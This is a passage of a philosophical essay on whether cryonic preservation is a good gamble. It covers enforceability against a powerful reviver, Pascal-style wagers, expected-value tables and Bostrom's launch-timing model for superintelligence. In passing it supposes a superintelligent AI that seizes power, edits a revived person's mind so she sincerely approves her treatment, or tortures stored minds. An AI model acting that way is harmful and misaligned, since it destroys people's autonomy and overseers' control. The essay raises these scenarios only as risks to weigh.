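The donors' lawyers probably drafted those endowments well, but they could do nothing against a government that changed the law. A reviver with that much power could likewise override the conditions set by the dead. Contracts and trusts can bind a company in a country with working courts because a judge can fine it, freeze its accounts or dismiss its trustees, but a judge cannot do this to an AI or a state that controls the police and the computers.

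Clever drafting does not make the woman's conditions enforceable. Mullock and Romanis mention a man whose will left his money to the local cremation society if his family failed to cremate him. This threat works on heirs who want the money, but a superintelligent AI that already controls the economy has no use for the woman's savings. She could require the trust to withhold payment until she wakes and confirms that the reviver is treating her well, but a reviver that can edit her mind can make her sincerely confirm it.

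The only precaution that does not need the reviver's cooperation is to leave it nothing to revive. If the woman wants to be stored but also wants her brain destroyed in an emergency, she needs someone she trusts, with access to the tank, to destroy it before the dangerous agent takes control. Others will have to take over the task after that person dies, for as long as she is in storage. Even if her brain is destroyed, an agent willing to accept a rough copy could still make one from her letters and photographs.

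A directive might still influence a reviver, however powerful, if the reviver cares what the person who wrote it wanted. She should therefore write for a well-meaning stranger who knows far more than she does about the future and very little about her. That reader will need her reasons as well as her conditions, because it will have to apply the conditions to situations she could not have imagined.

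## Is having oneself preserved a bet with nothing to lose?

The woman in liquid nitrogen could not make a future reviver keep to her conditions, so by signing up she gave power over herself to an agent she would never meet beforehand. Many supporters of cryonics think she risked nothing, because she was going to die anyway.

### Ettinger's wager

Robert Ettinger argued in 1964, in a passage that Story quotes, that people have nothing to lose by being frozen. If revival never becomes possible, "the frozen people will simply remain dead", as they would have if buried. If it does, they will wake to a long life in a better age. Ettinger thought this outcome so valuable that even a small chance of it was worth taking.

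In game theory, an option is *weakly dominant* if it never turns out worse than the alternative and sometimes turns out better. A person can choose such an option without knowing the odds, so an argument from weak dominance suits cryonics, where nobody knows them. An anthropologist who studied cryonics communities encountered this argument there as the "why not?" approach.

Preservation has drawbacks. Members pay a large fee, usually through life insurance, and relatives may find it harder to mourn someone who is in storage. Supporters consider these drawbacks trivial compared with the possible benefit of being revived. The bioethicist David Shaw calls the potential benefit "virtually infinite" and compares the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because heaven is worth so much.

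Richard Gibson sets out the comparison as a table in the Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation*.

| | Cryonics works | Cryonics doesn't work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Not preserved | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The sums are misleading because adding up each row treats success and failure as equally likely. The table also counts the benefit of revival twice, once as a gain for the person who wakes and again as a loss for the person who doesn't. Someone who chose burial is dead whether or not cryonics works, so both entries in that row should be 0. With that correction, preservation is the better choice if its chance of success is above one in three. The threshold is that high only because Gibson rates the wasted money as half as bad as revival is good. If it were a thousandth as bad, a chance of about one in a thousand would be enough.

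A more serious fault is that the table has no column for a revival that is worse than death.

### The outcome the wager leaves out

Story objects that preservation might leave someone in a trap situation, unable to end a life as the subject of agonizing research or a life of endless tedium in a company's virtual world. If either could happen, preservation can leave a person worse off than death would, so it is not weakly dominant. A similar objection to Pascal's wager is that God might send people to hell for believing out of self-interest.

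This step requires only that a trap be a live possibility, however likely or unlikely. Story calls a possibility live if something we know about the world counts in its favour. The way intelligent beings sometimes treat others counts in favour of a trap. Story ignores possibilities for which there is no evidence.

Someone trapped in a future they dislike can neither die nor be frozen again, the two ways out that Ettinger had offered doubters. Story adds that many deeply unhappy people would be unwilling to end their lives even if they were free to, so revival could leave them worse off too.

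Story's objection refutes the claim that preservation carries no risk, but preservation might still be a good gamble. Hardly any important choice is weakly dominant, that is, never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. People who marry, emigrate or have an operation could all end up worse off than if they had not.

Story accepts this. He takes no position on whether preservation is prudent. He says only that anyone who calls it a risk worth taking must first give reasons to think traps are unlikely compared with good outcomes. The kindness of the organisations that now look after the tanks is not reason enough, because others may be in charge by the time revival is possible.

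In an earlier article for the Prindle Institute, he went further. He compared preservation to a bet with unknown chances of winning or losing unknown sums, and concluded that declining was arguably safer and better. Declining is certainly safer, but it is better only if the likely losses outweigh the likely gains, and nobody knows whether they do. His more modest 2024 conclusion is easier to defend.

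How much the woman can rely on her present carers depends partly on how long she has to wait. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work in the field for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. Most thought provably reversible preservation of a whole mammal was decades away, and that preservation of a human would come later still, if ever. Superintelligent AI could make the wait much shorter. Some of the people who stored her might then still be alive to speak up for her, but the AI might have all the power.

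### A life she cannot judge in advance

Story's other objection applies even if every reviver is kind. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without having it, and also changes what she cares about. Having a first child is an example. Before the birth, a woman cannot know in any detail what being a parent will be like. She also can't decide whether to have a child by asking if one would fit her present plans, because she may long to travel the world now but care much less about it once she is a mother.

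Waking in the distant future would probably change a person at least as much. Story imagines someone in 400 BCE wondering whether life in the United States today would be good for them. It might well be, but they could not tell, because they would not know what it was like or how living there would change their standards. He thinks the woman likewise cannot tell whether life in the future would be good or bad for her, so she cannot simply count revival as a benefit. This problem is different from the difficulty of adapting, which a refugee can also face in a new country.

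Story does not think this objection is conclusive, since revival might not be transformative. He also thinks a person can rationally choose preservation to find out what the future is like, a common motive among people who sign up. But that reason differs from Ettinger's promise of a long and happy life.

The objection is too strong if it means that the woman can say nothing about the value of revival. A fifteen-year-old with leukaemia does not know what it is like to be sixty, and by then she will want different things, but she still has a reason to accept treatment. The girl has better evidence than the woman does, because she can see that most sixty-year-olds are glad to be alive, whereas nobody has yet been revived from storage. Still, some judgments survive almost any change of outlook. A person in 400 BCE could have known that agony is bad, and that a country where few children die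 is good in that respect.

### What the odds would have to be

If preservation is a gamble, the woman has to compare what she might win with what she might lose. Let being dead count as 0 and a good year of life as 1. G is the value of a good revival, and B is how bad a terrible one would be. On the simplest way of weighing risks, preservation is worth choosing if

p(good) × G > p(bad) × B + costs

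Suppose she has a 5 percent chance of 1,000 good years, an expected gain of 50 good years. The virtual world in Story's earlier article runs at 1,000 times normal speed for 50 years, so the person inside lives through 50,000 years of unbearable depression. In 2024 he made it ten times faster, which gives 500,000 years. If a bad year is as bad as a good year is good, a 0.1 percent chance of 50,000 bad years cancels her expected gain, and so does a 0.01 percent chance of 500,000.

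A 5 percent chance of success is mostly guesswork, though not absurd. One way to reach it starts with the roughly 25 percent chance that doctors surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues assigned to an excellently preserved brain. Suppose there is also a 50 percent chance that her preservation is that good, a 60 percent chance that storage lasts long enough, and a 70 percent chance that someone then builds the machines and revives her into a good life. Multiplying these four chances gives about 5 percent.

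Only the first figure comes from a survey. The second may be too optimistic, because McKenzie and colleagues found that practitioners themselves consider poor preservation, even under ideal conditions, one of the most likely causes of failure, along with distance from a team and badly performed procedures.

Other people choose different numbers. *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death*, a 2022 post on an effective altruism forum, assumes 10,000 good years, which it likens to a hundred different lives of a hundred years each. A 1 percent chance of that is worth 100 years on average, twice as much as the woman's 5 percent chance of 1,000 years. But after studying the subject for years, its author had "no idea how people are making these probability estimates".

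Apart from its cost, whether preservation is a good bet depends on the proportion of revivals that go terribly wrong, not on how likely revival is, because a woman who is never revived neither gains nor loses. With a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 50,000, preservation is a good bet if fewer than one revival in 51 goes terribly wrong. With a loss of 500,000, it has to be fewer than one in 501. A sceptic who thinks revival almost impossible therefore has little reason to fear a bad one, and the fee is a better reason to decline. If the fee cost the woman the equivalent of half a good year, a 0.05 percent chance of gaining 1,000 years would only just make up for it.

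The transformative experience objection affects the value of G. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the new years would be as good as her present ones, a 30 percent chance that they would be worth nothing to her, and a 20 percent chance that they would be half as bad as her present years are good. Each new year is then worth 0.4 on average, so 1,000 of them count as 400. The highest acceptable chance of a loss of 50,000 falls from 0.1 to 0.04 percent. Paul might reply that she has no basis for these figures either, but she still has to choose between preservation and burial.

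### How much caution is reasonable?

The formula assumes that the thousandth good year is worth as much as the first, and that a large loss matters only in proportion to its size and probability. Many people would reject both assumptions. For example, few would agree to toss a coin that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails.

One possible explanation is that extra years matter less to people who already have many. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) models this with a standard curve and a parameter from health economics, which amounts to raising the number of years to the power 0.74. This makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. On this curve, the woman's 1,000 years have a value of 166, and a 5 percent chance of them has a value of about 8.

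The effect on the decision depends on whether additional years of misery also count for less. If 50,000 bad years still count in full, the chance of them must be below about 0.017 percent to be acceptable. If the same curve applies to them, the loss shrinks to the equivalent of about 3,000 years, and a chance of nearly 0.3 percent becomes acceptable, which is more than the simple formula allowed. It is hard to believe that a year of unbearable depression hurts less because thousands came before it, though people do get used to some misfortunes.

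Some people think there is a limit to how much life is worth having. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On one version, dying before about seventy is bad, but living much beyond it adds little. The woman died at 45, so she could gain only about 25 years that matter, however long she lived after being revived, and a man who died at 95 could gain almost nothing.

Bostrom rejects the view. He thinks it appeals to people because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, which a society with cures for ageing might prevent. Even under present conditions, more than two thirds of the hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

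Other people give suffering extra weight. If a year of agony is ten times as bad as an ordinary good year is good, Story's 50,000 years become a loss equal to 500,000 good years. Some believe that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme torment. They should refuse preservation if it adds any chance of torment, but they would also have to refuse many ordinary benefits for the same reason.

Finally, someone may dislike risk itself, however she values each outcome. The standard theory of rational choice does not specify how much risk she should accept for the sake of goods such as years of life. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) describes this as a gap. If only the number of lives saved matters, everyone should prefer a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51 percent chance of saving 10, but the standard axioms do not require it. Some decision theorists reply that ethics should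 determine how much risk to accept.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a person give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. In a simple version, the woman starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of her chance of doing at least that well. The 5 percent chance of 1,000 good years is then worth 2.5 instead of 50, and a small chance of disaster counts about double.

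The table leaves out the costs and gives the highest chance of a terrible revival she could accept in exchange for a 5 percent chance of 1,000 good years.

| How she values the outcomes | Loss of 50,000 | Loss of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Later good years count less, bad years count in full | 0.017% | 0.0017% |
| Suffering counts ten times as much | 0.01% | 0.001% |
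| Only 25 more good years matter | 0.0025% | 0.00025% |
| Risk-weighted, with squared chances | 0.0025% | 0.00025% |

Two people with the same beliefs about the future can therefore reasonably make different choices. In the most cautious rows of the first column, the woman should accept only a fortieth of the risk the simple formula allows.

### Very small chances of very large harms

To use such a table, the woman would have to know whether her risk is nearer to 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent, and people are bad at telling small probabilities apart. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a 1998 experiment in which experimenters offered people $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, only one of which was deadly. About half refused.

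If those people were weighing money against risk in the ordinary way, they valued their lives at more than $220 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. But American roads kill a little over one person for every 100 million miles driven, so a one in a billion risk is roughly the risk of driving 140 yards. Most of them had probably taken a bigger risk that day to buy lunch. Some may have doubted that only one pill was deadly, which would be a sensible reason to refuse. The woman has even more reason to doubt any exact figure for her risk.

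One can also always imagine a worse outcome. If the virtual world ran a thousand times faster than in Story's 2024 version, the loss would be 500 million, and the woman could accept at most a one in ten million chance of it. Nobody could show that the chance is that low. Supporters can likewise imagine a billion happy years. If the imagined outcomes grow more extreme faster than they grow less likely, the answer depends on the most extreme ones. Treating the benefit as infinite, as Shaw nearly does, doesn't help, because an infinite loss would then be possible too, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no definite result.

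One response is to ignore every possibility below some cutoff, such as one in 100,000. But the result then depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. A hundred ways of being trapped might each have a one in 200,000 chance and fall below the cutoff, though together they add up to one in 2,000.

Story's test works better because it depends on whether there is evidence that something could happen, not on how probable it is. The woman can then group bad revivals by cause and ask how common each cause is likely to be. There are precedents for a company that profits from keeping people, but none for an AI that hates people who signed up for cryonics. This will not give her a precise probability, but it keeps invented horrors from outweighing everything else.

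### Would the same reasoning rule out medicine?

Supporters of cryonics often reply that an AI that wanted to scan and torture people could use the living as easily as the preserved. Anything that keeps people alive longer, from antibiotics to anti-ageing research, would therefore expose them to the same danger, and having a child would expose somebody new to it. Almost nobody gives up medicine or parenthood for fear of such a future, so supporters conclude that this fear cannot be a good reason to refuse preservation.

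This is a decisive reply to anyone who thinks that any chance of a terrible fate settles the matter. Its effect on the calculation is less clear. Suppose antibiotics would almost certainly give a sixty-year-old with pneumonia 20 more good years, but those years brought a 0.01 percent chance of a loss equivalent to 50,000 good years. The expected benefit would be about 20 and the expected loss 5, so she should take the antibiotics. The same formula can favour medicine and count against preservation, because medicine offers a nearly certain benefit in a familiar world.

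But if the extra years carried a 0.1 percent chance of that loss, the risk would subtract 50, and by the formula the patient would do better to refuse the antibiotics, which is absurd. Someone who refuses preservation because of a 0.1 percent risk therefore has to explain why the living face a much smaller one. This is easy if superintelligent AI is centuries away, because the patient will die long before it arrives. It is harder if superintelligent AI is likely within twenty years, because both the patient and the woman in the tank will be there when it arrives.

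One difference is that the living can respond to events. They can follow the news, vote, move to another country, go to court, make allies and change their preservation instructions. The woman made her choice once and has depended on other people since. This difference matters a great deal if the danger is a negligent company, since living customers can sue or leave. But if an AI had already seized power, the living might be able to do little more than the preserved, and the AI would have no reason to warn them.

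Preservation is easier to defend than having children in one respect. Most people who sign up for cryonics accept the risks of the future for themselves, whereas parents impose those risks on someone who has not agreed to them.

*Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* argues that storing brains would not add to *s-risk*, the risk of suffering on a vastly greater scale than any so far, because an AI that wanted to torture human minds could invent as many as it liked. That may be right about the total amount of suffering, but storing the woman's brain could still make her one of the victims. Refusing preservation would not reduce her risk to zero if, as Turchin thinks, an AI could rebuild her from records, so the formula should count only the risk that preservation adds.

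### Preservation and the race to superintelligence

So far the wager has concerned only the person preserved. In *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction* (2026), Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, first author on the surveys of neuroscientists and doctors, argues that preservation could also make the world safer. The Cryonics Society calls the essay speculative but unusually original.

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligent AI could cure ageing and most diseases, each year of delay would deprive about 60 million people of the chance of a cure. This is a powerful reason to build it quickly, even if it might go badly wrong. Zeleznikow-Johnston doubts that fear of death is the main motive of AI company leaders, but thinks they could use the argument to resist slowing down. If dying people could instead be preserved until there was a cure, there would be less pressure to take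 that risk.

To estimate how strong the case for haste might be, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. In his simplest model, people now have 40 more years to live on average. A successful superintelligence would reduce their risk of death to that of a healthy twenty-year-old and keep it there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it would therefore lengthen the average life even with a 97 percent chance that it kills everyone, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

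People can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. In Bostrom's first model of timing, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if people launch the AI today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is a little over nine years. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until the AI is ready, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

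Bostrom also finds that falling death rates would make longer delays worthwhile, even if people only expected the fall. But he discusses new medical treatments, not preservation. A simple extension of his first timing model gives a rough idea of what preservation might add. It assumes that everyone who dies before the launch is preserved, that a successful AI can revive some of them, and that a failed launch destroys them along with everyone else.

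| Chance of revival after a successful launch | Best delay if the initial risk is 20% | Best delay if the initial risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No preservation | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 5 percent | 1.1 years | 9.9 years |
| 25 percent | 3.2 years | 12.4 years |

Zeleznikow-Johnston's argument is therefore sound in principle, but with a 5 percent chance of revival it would justify only about five more months of caution. It depends on preservation becoming much better and reaching nearly everyone who dies, but only a few hundred people are in storage now. Preservation would make the most difference to the old and the sick, who in Bostrom's model have the most to gain from an early launch.

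Preserving people could also increase the pressure to develop emulation quickly. A reader of *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* pointed out that having many patients waiting for emulation might give society a reason to develop it without thinking carefully about the dangers.

Bostrom's model, set out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is controversial. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. When he posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and stressed that it left out other important factors. The model includes only the interests of people who already exist, so it leaves the loss of all future generations out of the harm of extinction. Anyone who cares about those generations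 has a strong reason to wait longer, with or without preservation.

The people already in storage have the least reason of anyone to hurry the launch of a superintelligence. Fifty more years in liquid nitrogen would make almost no difference to the woman's brain, but a superintelligence launched too early might destroy her, or revive her for its own purposes.
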